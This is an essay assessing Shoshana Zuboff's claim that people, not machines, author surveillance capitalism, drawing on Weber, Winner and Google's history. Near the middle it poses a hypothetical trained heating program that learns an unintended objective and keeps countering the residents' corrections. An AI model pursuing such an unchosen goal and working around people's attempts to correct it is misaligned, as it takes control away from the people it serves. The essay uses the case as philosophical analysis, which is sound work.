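# Zuboff's Claim That People, Not Machines, Author Surveillance Capitalism, and Whether It Holds for AI Agents

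## The theory of surveillance capitalism in brief

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economic order in which companies take human experience as free raw material, use it to predict and shape what people do, and profit from the results. Zuboff is an American social psychologist and a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. As a student at Harvard she studied with B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist of the day, and much of her later work argues against his view of people. She did not coin the phrase "surveillance capitalism", as Rob Lucas notes in a critical essay for New Left Review, but hers is the version most readers now have in mind. She holds that people built this order to make money, that this purpose directs the technology, and that democracies can therefore restrain or outlaw the order.

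Zuboff developed the theory in *Big other* (2015), an article for the *Journal of Information Technology*, from two papers by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, on what companies can do once a computer is in the middle of every transaction. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a book of almost 700 pages, came out in English in 2019 and made the theory famous. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (2022), she recast it as a struggle between two institutional orders over who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. Zuboff had long been interested in who decides what computers are for. She recalls in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, her 1988 study of computers at work, grew out of a question from a paper-mill manager, who asked her in 1981 whether everyone would end up working for a smart machine or the machine would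 have smart people around it.

### From experience to sale

That recollection opens the first chapter of the 2019 book, which also has her shortest account of how the business works. The process begins when a person does something for her own reasons, such as looking up a symptom or driving to work. A company records the act as data and uses some of the data to make its service faster or more accurate. Zuboff calls the rest behavioral surplus, meaning behavioral data the company doesn't need to improve the service. The company feeds the surplus into machine-learning systems to make what she calls prediction products, which are calculations of what a person or a group will do now, soon or later. It then sells these to other businesses. Zuboff calls the markets for them "behavioral futures markets", a phrase borrowed from the commodity exchanges, though the product sold is usually an advertising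 slot whose price depends on a forecast.

In Zuboff's account, users are the source of the raw material, and the customers are the businesses that buy predictions about them. She doesn't count users as customers, since they pay nothing, or as workers, since they earn no wages. She also rejects the popular saying that the user of a free service is the product.

She thinks this arrangement frees companies from an old constraint. Henry Ford paid his men five dollars a day, knowing that a mass-production company needed a public able to buy its cars. Zuboff calls this mutual dependence reciprocity, and she measures its decline by comparing Detroit with Silicon Valley. In 1990 the three largest Detroit carmakers had revenues of $250 billion and employed 1.2 million people. In 2014 the three largest Silicon Valley companies took in almost the same amount with 137,000 employees. Lucas finds her picture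 of the older capitalism rosy, and she does pass quickly over how hard workers had to fight for what they got. But the difference in headcount is real, and a search engine's users are not the people who pay for it.

### Google's turn of 2001

Zuboff's main example is Google, which she credits with inventing surveillance capitalism. As Zuboff (2019) recounts in *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance*, each search produced data beyond its keywords, such as the phrasing, the spelling, how long the user lingered, what they clicked and where they were. Google at first stored these logs haphazardly and ignored them. Then Amit Patel, a young Stanford graduate student, saw that they could yield detailed stories about each user, and the company's engineers realized that the search engine could learn from them. The logs improved the results and helped with new features such as spell check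 and translation. Better results brought more searches, which produced more logs. Zuboff calls this loop the behavioral value reinvestment cycle. All the value Google took from its users went back to them through better service, so there was nothing left over to sell.

This arrangement suited everyone except the investors. Google's *Form S-1* (2004), the filing it made to sell shares to the public, records a loss of $14.7 million for 2000 on revenue of $19.1 million. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, disliked advertising. They had written in 1998 that search engines funded by it would be biased toward advertisers and away from the needs of consumers. Only seven people worked on AdWords, Google's advertising program. In April 2000 the dot-com bubble burst, and some of Google's backers threatened to withdraw. Late that year the founders told the AdWords team to find ways to make more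 money. Page wanted advertisers to stop picking keywords and let Google pick for them. To do that, Google needed to know which ads would suit which searches, and it could use its logs to find out.

The gain came from a change in how Google ranked ads. A rival, Overture, already auctioned places on the results page. Google improved on the auction by giving the best place to the advertiser likely to pay the most in total. It calculated this by multiplying the price per click by its own estimate of the chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser offers $1.00 a click and one viewer in a hundred will click, while a second offers 60 cents and three in a hundred will click. The first ad earns Google an average of 1 cent per showing and the second earns 1.8 cents, so the second wins despite its lower bid. Better estimates meant more money from the same page, and the data Google had used to help people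 find things now also helped it set the value of their attention.

In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, the third chapter of her 2019 book, Zuboff rests much of her case on a patent that three Google computer scientists filed in 2003. They proposed to build a profile of each user from searches, pages viewed and the behavior of other users, even where the user had told Google nothing. For example, an ad for prostate cancer screening might go only to profiles marked male and 45 or over. Zuboff reads the patent as a plan to get around people's decisions to keep things to themselves, and the text supports her, since the inventors list privacy considerations among the reasons profiles may be incomplete. But a patent is better evidence of what engineers had in mind than of what Google was running that year. A Google executive whom she quotes on predicting clicks spoke of using "all the information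 we had about the query", not about the person.

Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001, the year of its first profit, to $3.2 billion in 2004, the year it went public, an increase of 3,590 percent. (Zuboff's third chapter gives $3.5 billion for 2004, but her own percentage fits the lower figure, which appears in Google's annual report, the *Form 10-K* for 2005.) Google paid $1.2 billion of the 2004 total to the websites that carried its ads and the partners that sent it searches. What it kept was still about 23 times its entire 2001 revenue.

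Zuboff calls this growth "definitive evidence" that the surplus was working, but this claim is too strong. In its annual report, Google attributed the growth from 2003 to 2004 mainly to more paid clicks and more ads displayed. It attributed those increases to heavier traffic, more partner sites, more advertisers and some improvements in how it made money from each visit. Better predictions must account for some of the extra clicks, but outsiders can't tell from the company's accounts how many.

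Zuboff's dates also vary. She puts the founders' decision in late 2000 and calls 2002 the year surveillance capitalism took root, but her 2019 article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* places the turn in 2001. Google's filings suggest that the change happened in stages. The company launched AdWords in the last quarter of 2000, made its first profit in 2001, and moved AdWords entirely to pay-per-click pricing in early 2002.

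Lucas objects more fundamentally to the word "surplus". Data do not get used up, and the same line in a log can both improve a search result and help to price an ad. What Zuboff calls a surplus is therefore a second use of the same data rather than a quantity left over. He seems to be right, since in Zuboff's own history Google kept improving search with the logs it had begun using for advertising. But the objection only partly weakens her account, because even without a measurable surplus, the turn of 2001 was a decision by identifiable people to use existing data for a new purpose.

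### Scale, scope and action

Once Google's results were public, other companies copied its method, and Zuboff argues that competition among them then shaped how the method developed. She describes this competitive pressure as a set of economic imperatives, which she groups under three headings.

The first is scale. Predictions improve with more data, so a company that collects less will predict worse and lose customers to one that collects more. Page anticipated where this could lead in a 2001 conversation that Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, wrote down. Page said that sensors, storage and cameras were all cheap, and that a person's whole life would become searchable.

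Companies next seek scope, meaning different kinds of data, because past a certain point more of the same kind adds little. Zuboff says they extend collection beyond the screen into cars, kitchens and streets. Amazon, for instance, arranged to put its Alexa voice assistant in nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort, and made deals with builders to install its speakers in the ceilings of new houses. She says companies also collect data on people's voices, faces and posture, and use software to try to infer their mood or character.

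The third heading, economies of action, is Zuboff's most original, and the rest of her theory depends on it. Economies of scale and scope are familiar from industrial history, but a company that sells predictions can also improve them by stepping in to make the predicted behavior happen. Her best-known case is Pokémon Go, a phone game from Niantic Labs, a company that began inside Google. Players walked real streets in search of imaginary creatures, and restaurants, bars and shops paid to have the game lead players to their doors. She also cites Facebook's experiments on its users' emotions, after which the company's researchers reported that online messages could pass a mood from one person to another without either noticing. Varian gave another example, suggesting that a lender could keep a car from starting once the borrower stopped paying.

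These cases show that companies try to shape behavior and sometimes succeed, but they are weaker support for Zuboff's larger claim that the whole system is heading toward certainty. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that his company's methods could make people do things, but his example was a change in what five percent of them did. That may be worth a great deal to a drugstore, but it leaves most people's behavior unchanged. Lucas adds that shoppers have limited money, so guaranteeing a sale to one advertiser means withholding it from another, and a company with many paying clients would do best to predict just well enough to keep them all. Neither point refutes a more modest version of the claim, that competing companies will be drawn to shape behavior where doing so is more profitable than watching it.

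Zuboff calls the connected devices and software that monitor, compute and modify behavior "Big Other." The name plays on Orwell's Big Brother, but Big Other records only what people do, not what it means to them. Instrumentarian power is the power to know and shape people's behavior for others' ends through Big Other. Zuboff refuses to call this power totalitarian because those who hold it need neither violence nor an ideology.

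The key words in the definition are "others' ends", and in every case above those others are easy to name. Page and Brin wanted to save their company, the advertisers wanted clicks, the restaurants wanted diners, and the lender wanted his money. The software did much of the work, but people chose the goals it served.

AI agents make it harder to assume that people author this power. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to reach a goal. If asked to find a cheap flight, an agent might search several sites, compare the fares, fill in the forms and pay, without anyone approving each step. Along the way, it may come to pursue a goal that neither the company that developed it nor the company that deployed it chose. Zuboff built her theory to find the people behind the machine, so does it still hold when an agent acts on a goal nobody chose?

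## The claim that surveillance capitalism is a logic and not a technology

In a section of the first chapter of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) describes surveillance capitalism as "a logic that imbues technology and commands it into action." By a logic she means a way of making money, with its own methods, markets and competitive pressures. Companies that follow it use platforms, algorithms and machine intelligence, but she denies that it is the same thing as any of these. In the metaphor of the section's title, "The Puppet Master, Not the Puppet," economic imperatives are the puppet master and machines are the puppets. An agent acting on a goal nobody chose would be awkward for this claim.

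Zuboff argues that technology gets its ends from the economic purposes of the people who build and use it. The same technology can therefore serve quite different purposes, and it has. So when technology does harm, she blames the purpose it serves, writing that capitalism "assigns the price tag of subjugation and helplessness."

### What Zuboff takes from Weber

The idea that technology gets its ends from elsewhere comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (d. 1920). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1947) defines the technology of an action as all the means used in it, as opposed to its end, so he finds techniques of prayer, lovemaking and musical performance as well as of mining. He calls a question economic when it involves weighing one end against another. Suppose an engineer must make a machine part out of iron or platinum. As long as she has plenty of both,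 she asks only which works better, which is a technical question. Her question becomes economic once she considers what else people could do with the platinum.

In Zuboff's summary, economic action determines the objectives and technology provides the "appropriate means." That is fair to Weber, but he uses "economic" so broadly that the planners of an economy without private profit would face the platinum question too. In this broad sense, technology serves economic ends almost by definition, since Weber uses "technology" for the part of an action that doesn't choose ends. Zuboff needs the narrower claim that the ends are those of capital. She writes that in a modern capitalist society, technology always has been and always will be an expression of economic objectives.

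She supports this with a sentence in which Weber calls it a fundamental fact that modern technological development has been "so largely oriented economically to profit making." She leaves out his next sentence, where he adds that this orientation "has by no means stood alone." He gives some credit to impractical dreamers, people with other-worldly interests and people preoccupied with artistic problems, but says the main influence has been economic at all times. Weber therefore supports Zuboff on what has mattered most, but she claims that something is always so when he said only that it was largely so.

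Zuboff's own history includes an exception in American security agencies, which weren't trying to make a profit. She writes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, they were inclined to shelter and copy what Google could do, for the sake of total knowledge.

### The Aware Home and the Nest thermostat

To show that one technology can serve different purposes, Zuboff compares two smart homes. The earlier is the Aware Home, a house full of sensors planned by computer scientists at Georgia Tech in a project she dates to 2000. She describes its information system as a "closed loop" with only two nodes, which the occupants would control completely, keeping all the data on computers they wore.

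The team's own plans were looser. *The Aware Home* (Kidd, Orr and colleagues, 1999) describes a house with two identical living spaces, so that people could live on one floor while researchers built prototypes on the other. Load-sensitive tiles would identify people by their footsteps. The team could already do this more than 90 percent of the time in a group of about ten. Radio tags would help people find their keys, wallets and glasses. The researchers saw that such a house would monitor its occupants constantly, and wrote that occupants needed to know where the information went and to control it.

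But the team mentions storing personal data on a wearable computer only as one method they "may use." The phrase "closed loop" doesn't appear in their paper, and they didn't intend the loop to be closed. They wanted adult children to be able to follow the activity in an aging parent's home, and they wanted the house to detect a crisis so that outside services could come. They also wanted the occupants to have control, but had not yet designed a way to provide it. Zuboff is still right about the spirit of the project, since the team took it for granted that the occupants should decide, and the paper describes no plan to sell the data the house collected.

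Zuboff uses Google's Nest thermostat as an example from the smart-home market, which was worth $36 billion by 2018. The thermostat senses motion, learns the household's habits, and can collect data from connected cars, ovens, fitness trackers and beds. It sends its data to Google's servers. Zuboff writes that Nest's terms let the company share personal information with third parties for prediction and sale, and that Nest takes no responsibility for what they do with it. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer who connected the thermostat to other devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. A customer who refuses Nest's terms loses the updates that keep the thermostat safe and reliable, and their pipes may freeze.

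The comparison supports her up to a point. A thermostat has to detect whether anyone is at home, but it can heat a house without anyone passing that information to unnamed buyers. People at Nest also wrote terms that made safety updates depend on the customer's consent, though the sensors didn't require this.

The Aware Home is a limited test of this claim because it was a laboratory. It received money from a State of Georgia research program, and the team expected its first residents to be students working on the project. Years later, Kientz (2008) still described the three-story, 5,040-square-foot house as a "living laboratory". The researchers showed that engineers could design a sensing house around the people in it, but they never had to find out whether a company could survive by selling one. This matters because Zuboff says competition drives companies to surveillance. Google's shift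 in 2001 is a better test because the same company put the same search logs to a new use.

### What the digital contributes

Even if the same machines can serve different purposes, the harm may not come entirely from the purpose. Zuboff concedes that surveillance capitalism is "unimaginable outside the digital milieu." In her article on collective action, she adds that it is easy to imagine the digital without surveillance capitalism. If so, surveillance capitalism requires both digital technology and the economic logic, and neither is sufficient alone.

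Zuboff's comparison of the two homes keeps the machinery roughly fixed and varies the purpose. If we instead keep the wish for profit fixed and vary the machinery, the outcome also changes. Advertisers in 1951 would have paid well to know what each customer was about to do, but they had no way to follow millions of people around. Zuboff recommends deleting the word "technology" from our vocabularies to see how quickly capitalism's objectives come into view. The exercise is useful, but it makes it hard to explain why surveillance capitalism began around 2001 and not fifty years earlier.

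Some of the danger also comes from the sensors themselves, whoever owns them. Kidd and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a set of keys in a house with sensors. The system shows that the keys were last detected with Jane, at the front door, at 8:30 in the morning, and the person concludes that she took them to work by accident. This is useful to a roommate, but the same information could put Jane in danger if the person asking were a husband she was trying to leave, even if no company sold anything.

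Zuboff still has good reason to blame people. If a landlord ignores bad wiring and the building burns down, we blame the landlord, even though the fire also needed oxygen. We blame people for what they could have done differently, and the people who ran Google and Nest could have done many things differently. Her conclusion is therefore sound as a claim about responsibility, but it is incomplete as a claim about causes because it leaves out the part technology played.

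### Whether machines have politics

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, challenged Zuboff's position decades before she adopted it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) considers the maxim that what matters is not technology but the social or economic system around it. He calls it a needed corrective for people who look only at the technology, but says that, taken literally, it implies technical things don't matter at all. He thinks they do matter, because a design can settle a political question.

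Winner's best-known case is a set of about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He relies on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York. On Caro's account, Moses wanted the bridges too low for buses, some with as little as nine feet of clearance, to keep poor and black people away from his parks. If Caro is right, Moses acted from prejudice and not for profit. Winner also tells of Cyrus McCormick II, who in the 1880s spent about $500,000 on molding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he gave them up after three years. By then he had used them to replace the skilled men who had organized a union, and the union was gone.

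Zuboff could accept both stories, since each has a man directing events. But the bridges kept stopping buses whether or not Moses was still there to want it, which fits her claim less well. Winner points out that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and lose that freedom as they invest money and form habits. Even if a legislature outlawed surveillance capitalism tomorrow, millions of thermostats would still send their readings to a company's servers until somebody rebuilt them.

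The mechanical tomato harvester is a harder case for Zuboff, because nobody seems to have intended its effects. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and made sense only for large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two scholars who studied the episode found that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a long habit of research at publicly supported universities that suited big agriculture, and Zuboff would recognize the economic interests involved.

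Winner thinks a few technologies leave almost no choice about how power is arranged. Any government that keeps an atom bomb, whatever its politics, needs a strict chain of command around it. He contrasts these with technologies that are only "strongly compatible" with some arrangement of power. Large-scale prediction of behavior probably belongs in this second group. It works better when a few organizations hold everyone's records, as Zuboff's imperative of scale implies, and this would be true for ministries as well as companies.

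Zuboff's early work left more room for such effects. Social Thought Radio's *Shoshana Zuboff* summarizes her 1988 research as finding that technology isn't neutral, and that its intrinsic characteristics open up some human experiences and close off others. People then make their choices within those limits. This account is better than the puppet metaphor, or at least reminds us that a puppet's construction limits how it can be moved.

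### When the means change the ends

Winner's other challenge, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), is that large technical systems usually involve what he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." He argues that the order we normally assume, in which someone has an end in mind, picks a tool and judges the result by that end, is the exception in these systems.

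One of his examples is the American college entrance test. A computer could score only pencil marks on a sheet, so the test didn't measure writing. Teachers and students adapted to what it did measure, and so people began changing education to suit a test meant to measure it. An official of the testing organization warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test didn't require it.

Winner's example of an organization in search of a purpose is NASA. After it had put men on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, trips to Mars and Venus, and colonies on asteroids. Winner noticed that the argument each time was that the country must not break up such a fine team of people and equipment. NASA is a public agency, so the urge to find work for an existing apparatus evidently doesn't depend on profit. Google's turn in 2001 fits this pattern only in part, because Google found a way to earn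 money in its logs, but the pressure to earn it came from investors.

It is hard to say how much of modern life works this way. Winner offers reverse adaptation as a hypothesis with illustrations, and he says outright that it isn't universal. He suggests testing it by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows each pattern, but he doesn't carry out the test.

Winner also supports Zuboff's claim more than his title suggests. He writes that all technologies have a purpose in their original design. He does say that technical systems can become "severed from the ends originally set for them", but by a system he means people and machines together, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking." NASA's managers wanted the shuttle, and so did the engineers whose jobs depended on it. If Winner is right, the ends a technology serves are still people's ends, even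 though they don't always come before the technology or from economics.

### Whether a machine can have an end of its own

Zuboff claims that technologies are "always economic means, not ends in themselves." Weber's dreamers and Moses's bridges already cast doubt on the word "economic". The rest of the claim is harder to test. If "technology" means the means used in an action, as it does for Weber, then no example could count against the claim, because a machine that stopped being a means would no longer be technology. Weber himself didn't think that things always had the same role. He says that we understand a machine through its relation to human action "in the role either of means or of end", and he remarks that force, the characteristic means of politics, sometimes becomes an end in itself.

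The claim tells us something about machines only if some possible machine would refute it. A good candidate would be a machine that worked toward a result no maker, owner or user had chosen, and kept reaching it by different routes as conditions changed. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, because although it gets the house to 68 degrees in any weather, somebody chose that temperature. The tomato harvester doesn't qualify either. Nobody chose the ruin of the small growers, but the machine wasn't working toward it and would have picked tomatoes the same way if those growers had all prospered.

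A trained system might qualify because of how engineers make it. They choose a score rather than writing rules for what it should do, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers over many trials until it scores well. A company might, for example, train a heating program and score it by how seldom the residents touch the dial. If the hall is exactly as warm as the bedrooms in every training house, the program can score equally well by keeping the bedrooms comfortable or by keeping the hall at 70 degrees, and the company can't tell from the score which it has learned.

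Now the company installs the program in a house with a drafty hall. The bedrooms become far too hot because the program runs the furnace to keep the hall at 70. When someone closes the vent in the hall, the program opens another. Its learned objective, meaning the result its behavior tends toward, is a warm hall. The company did not choose that objective, although it chose the score, the training houses and the customers.

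Weber came close to imagining such a thing. He wrote that there could be a rational technique for "achieving ends which no one desires", and pictured someone using the most modern methods to manufacture ordinary air. But he thought of this as a technical amusement, so someone in his example still decides to do it.

The heating program corrects for whatever the family does, whereas a broken thermostat lets the temperature drift. A defender of Zuboff might call the program merely faulty, and it is faulty, but in this unusual way. The family could predict its next move better by asking what would keep the hall warm than by reading the company's business plan.

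The defender could also point out that the program is still a means, because the company uses it to make money. That's true, but a gardener is also a means to the person who hires him, and he has ends of his own. A learned objective would therefore prove that a technology can remain a means while working toward an end its owner never gave it, which Zuboff assumes can't happen.

A heating program presumably wants nothing, so it may seem wrong to talk about its ends. Weber would probably have agreed, because he treated whatever people can't relate to an intended purpose as "devoid of meaning". His example was a medieval flood on the Dutch coast that may have set off migrations. On this view the warm hall is like bad weather, a circumstance for people to cope with. Zuboff could accept that, but she would have to give up the "always", because a technology would then do some things that nobody's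 purposes explain.

Only experiments can settle whether AI agents acquire objectives of this kind. If they do, the economic logic will still explain a good deal. It would explain why the company built and sold the heating program, and perhaps why it ignored the complaints, but not why the program heats the hall.

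## Inevitabilism, and why Zuboff rejects it

Zuboff has a practical reason for denying that machines have ends of their own. A company that can blame its technology for a practice doesn't have to defend the practice. In chapter 7 of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she calls the doctrine that a technology makes a commercial practice unavoidable "inevitabilism". She thinks it is "a cunning fraud" that makes people feel helpless about other people's choices.

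The chapter is about ubiquitous computing, the project of putting connected sensors into homes, streets, cars and bodies. Its promoters were very sure of the future. Joseph Paradiso, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, expected "a revolutionary phase shift" like the arrival of the web. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, and Jared Cohen began their 2013 book *The New Digital Age* by predicting that everyone on Earth would soon be connected. When critics objected, Schmidt and Cohen added an afterword saying that many of the changes were inevitable and that "bemoaning" the technology sector's growth distracted people from the real question.

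Zuboff places this confidence in a line of modern utopias that includes Marxism. Marx wrote in 1848 that the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat were equally inevitable. The parallel is apt, but it weakens part of her case. She says that every doctrine of inevitability undermines human agency and resistance, yet Marx's readers founded parties, organized strikes and made revolutions, often because they believed their victory was inevitable. Belief in an inevitable future seems to discourage mainly the people who expect to lose by it. This narrower claim still supports Zuboff's argument, because she worries about the people whose homes would be full of other people's sensors.

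### Schmidt and the search histories

Her clearest example is a remark Schmidt made in 2009, when he was Google's chief executive. The public had just learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely, so police and intelligence agencies could obtain them. When an interviewer asked him about this, Schmidt answered that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time."

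Zuboff replies that "search engines do not retain, but surveillance capitalism does." She objects that Schmidt, by making search engines the subject of his sentence, presented his own company's decision as a fact about a kind of machine. She makes the same point about ankle bracelets, which are only equipment that the criminal justice system uses to monitor prisoners.

Zuboff is right that Google had a choice. If Google had deleted every record after a month, someone looking for a plumber would still have found one. Google would have had less data to learn from and to price its ads with, but a company can weigh that loss against its users' privacy.

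But her correction goes too far. In her own history, Google was already keeping and using its logs before it found a way to make money from them. A search engine run by a charity would probably also keep some records for some time, which is all that Schmidt's words literally assert. The owner of a search engine has a reason to keep records because they are useful, but that doesn't determine how long to keep them or who else may see them, which is what worried people.

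### What the engineers told Zuboff

Between 2012 and 2015, Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists and internet of things specialists from 19 companies, who had a combined 586 years of experience in high technology. She asked each of them why so many people say that ubiquitous computing is inevitable. She reports that nearly all of them saw such talk as a Trojan horse for powerful economic imperatives, and that all of them regretted the lack of critical discussion.

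These insiders had no obvious reason to criticize their own industry, so their agreement is some evidence. But Zuboff asked them why people *say* it is inevitable, which encourages answers about motives. An engineer who thought ubiquitous computing was coming simply because sensors were getting cheaper would have had to answer a different question to say so.

The three people Zuboff quotes also differ more than her summary suggests. A marketing director told her that most consumers felt no need for the devices, and that Silicon Valley had settled on them as "the next big thing" because its firms needed to grow. That is Zuboff's own view. The other two said that the internet of things was inevitable. One of them, a senior systems architect, compared it to getting to the Pacific Ocean and called it manifest destiny, the slogan of Americans who wanted their country to spread across the continent.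 But people worked very hard to bring that expansion about, through purchases, treaties and a war with Mexico that many members of Congress opposed.

The remaining answer came from a senior engineer, who asked Zuboff to imagine standing on a mountaintop with a hammer, a vast pile of cheap nails, and boards as far as she could see. The hammer is machine learning, the nails are the new sensors, and the boards are the unconnected world. Every nail you drive in earns money, so you would hammer like crazy and never stop "unless somebody makes you stop", and there is nobody up there to do it. The engineer concluded that the internet of everything was inevitable. But that conclusion holds only as long as nobody with authority intervenes, and a legislature could.

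### Why people believe it

Zuboff thinks inevitabilism is a fraud committed by the leaders of the big technology companies, but she also borrows a less sinister explanation from Winner, whose idea of reverse adaptation already fitted her puppet metaphor badly. He wrote that people had accepted the disruptions of modern technology as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask whether there were other possibilities." He called the result drift, meaning an accumulation of consequences that nobody had anticipated. Because any proposal to limit innovation broke a taboo, people let the changes happen and later looked back on them with curiosity and, Zuboff adds, remorse.

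Drift is hard to reconcile with Zuboff's claim that the practices of surveillance capitalism are "meticulously calculated", because people can't calculate consequences they don't anticipate. Perhaps the managers calculated the practices and the rest of us drifted into accepting them. Exposing the practices should help a great deal if the trouble is fraud, but it may not if the trouble is habit, since people could agree with all of Zuboff's book and still click "accept".

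Zuboff's chapter doesn't mention Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, but his argument would have supported hers. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the myth of inevitability a tranquilizer of the conscience, because people who believe in it no longer feel responsible for what they do. On his account, the engineers may be comforting themselves rather than lying to the public or failing to think. This would explain how two of Zuboff's interviewees could describe the money behind the internet of things so clearly and still call it inevitable.

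### Determinism, forecasts and rivals

Several other claims resemble inevitabilism, and Zuboff's arguments don't apply to all of them. Technological determinism, for example, is a general theory of history in which technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. Inevitabilism is a claim about a particular commercial practice, usually made by someone who profits from it. Someone could believe that cheap computers were bound to transform office work without believing that they required Google to sell predictions. Zuboff tends to treat the two claims as one, which makes her task look easier than it is, because showing that Google could have deleted its logs doesn't refute a general theory of history.

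A forecast is different again, because it estimates what will happen given what people are likely to do, and the forecaster may hope to be wrong. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will probably get lung disease wants him to quit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes about the speed of AI in the same spirit. He says that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the big AI companies' software. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei is urging lawmakers to hurry, which would be pointless if nothing they did could matter.

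Forecasts presented as inevitable can also fail. In 2016 Dan Doctoroff, the head of Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, described its collaborations with sixteen more American cities as "inevitable". The next year Sidewalk won the chance to plan a new district in Toronto. In May 2020 Doctoroff abandoned that project, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

The claim that "if we don't, a rival will" is the hardest of these to dismiss. In a simple model, two AI companies can each race or go slow. If both go slow, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, they take dangerous shortcuts and each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. So both race and end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the term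 in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Now suppose a government takes 2 from any company that races. Racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, and racing together brings minus 1, so each company does better by going slow, even though the technology hasn't changed. A manager who says "a rival will" may therefore be describing his own company's position accurately and still be wrong to conclude that nobody can do anything.

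Zuboff relies on a version of this claim too. In the same chapter where she attacks inevitabilism, she writes that for surveillance capitalists the move from the screen into the physical world "is not a choice", and that they make it "because they must." She can hold both views as long as the "must" comes from competition under rules that governments can change. But then she is a little unfair when she says that the people in charge could control surveillance capitalism and "merely choose not to do so", because on her own theory a single company that restrained itself would lose customers to one that didn't.

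### Whether people can unmake what they made

In Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, bank agents say that men made the bank but can't control it. Zuboff answers that men and women made surveillance capitalism and "they can control it." She thinks they should do so through collective action rather than individual self-protection. She criticizes stronger encryption, better anonymity and personal ownership of data because she thinks such measures "only acknowledge the inevitability of commercial surveillance."

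Governments have stopped some of what Google wanted to do. Zuboff's notes cover the case of Street View, the service for which Google's cars photograph the world's roads. Google stopped taking the pictures in Germany in 2011. India blocked the service, and Google decided that the conditions Germany and Austria had set were too burdensome to meet. Street View came to India in 2022, and the cars returned to Germany in 2023. But for about a decade, Google didn't photograph roads for Street View in two large countries, even though it had the technology to do so.

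Zuboff (2026), in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, an essay for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, blames a group of corporate power brokers for the collapse of democracy around the world. The summary at the head of the essay calls for the abolition of business practices that do unacceptable moral and human harm, and cites two precedents: "We did it with child labor. And with slavery." Zuboff opens with a 2019 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become president of the European Commission, plainly rejected inevitabilism by saying that for Europeans "new technologies will never mean new values".

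The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a profitable practice is permanent. Slaveholders also said the economy couldn't do without slavery, which was far older than Google is. But the history is less encouraging than the two short sentences suggest. In the United States, ending slavery took a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Congress passed a national child labor law in 1916, the Supreme Court struck it down two years later, and Congress didn't pass a lasting one until 1938. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children worldwide were still in child labor in 2024.

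Reformers also ended child labor partly through the kind of half measure that Zuboff dislikes. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 still let textile mills employ nine-year-olds for up to nine hours a day. The act was a step toward ending the practice, even though it could be read as accepting child labor as inevitable. Limits on what companies may do with personal data could turn out to be a similar step.

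A bigger gap in the argument is that people may be unable to control something now even if they could have avoided it at the start. In 1935 Australian sugar scientists imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland, hoping they would eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads did little about the beetles and bred very fast. The decision to release them was as free as any that Google's founders made, but there are now many millions across northern Australia, and no government knows how to get rid of them.

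Zuboff compares the early Google to an invasive species in a landscape without predators because it met little resistance from law or competitors. The comparison supports her opponents' view better than her own, since people who introduce a species often fail to remove it. Her complaint that people blame the monster and not Victor Frankenstein has the same problem, since Frankenstein spends much of the novel unable to stop what he made.

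Unlike slavery, the toads can carry on without us. Slavery continued only because people bought, guarded and hunted other people every day, and because courts helped them. It ended when enough of them stopped, or when an army made them stop. In this respect, surveillance capitalism is much more like slavery than like the toads. Someone has to pay for the servers and sell the advertising, and a court can fine the company that does. So I would argue for Zuboff's conclusion on different grounds, that people can end surveillance capitalism because it continues only as long as they keep making it.

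Rejecting inevitabilism doesn't imply that surveillance capitalism would be easy to end. Zuboff says that people now need the internet for ordinary social life and can hardly leave the companies that run it.

### The dispute over pacing AI

The same argument is now going on about AI, and some participants use Zuboff's word, "inevitabilism". Tom Renner's 2025 blog post *The sound of inevitability* takes the word from her book and applies it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A friend of Renner's who won international debating competitions said the only trick was to get everyone discussing the matter in your terms. Renner thinks technology leaders do this with AI by asking how people will adapt to the future, so that nobody asks whether people want it.

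Renner's examples make different kinds of claims. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg as predicting that people will learn to coexist with AI as its collaborators. Ginni Rometty, the former head of IBM, warns that people who use AI will replace those who don't, which applies the earlier claim about rivals to workers. Andrew Ng's line that "AI is the new electricity" needn't imply inevitability, since governments set the price of electricity and lent money to wire farms that private companies had passed over. Renner also doubted that language models were the future, and their progress since then has weakened that doubt. His main point, that people have choices about how to use them, doesn't depend on it.

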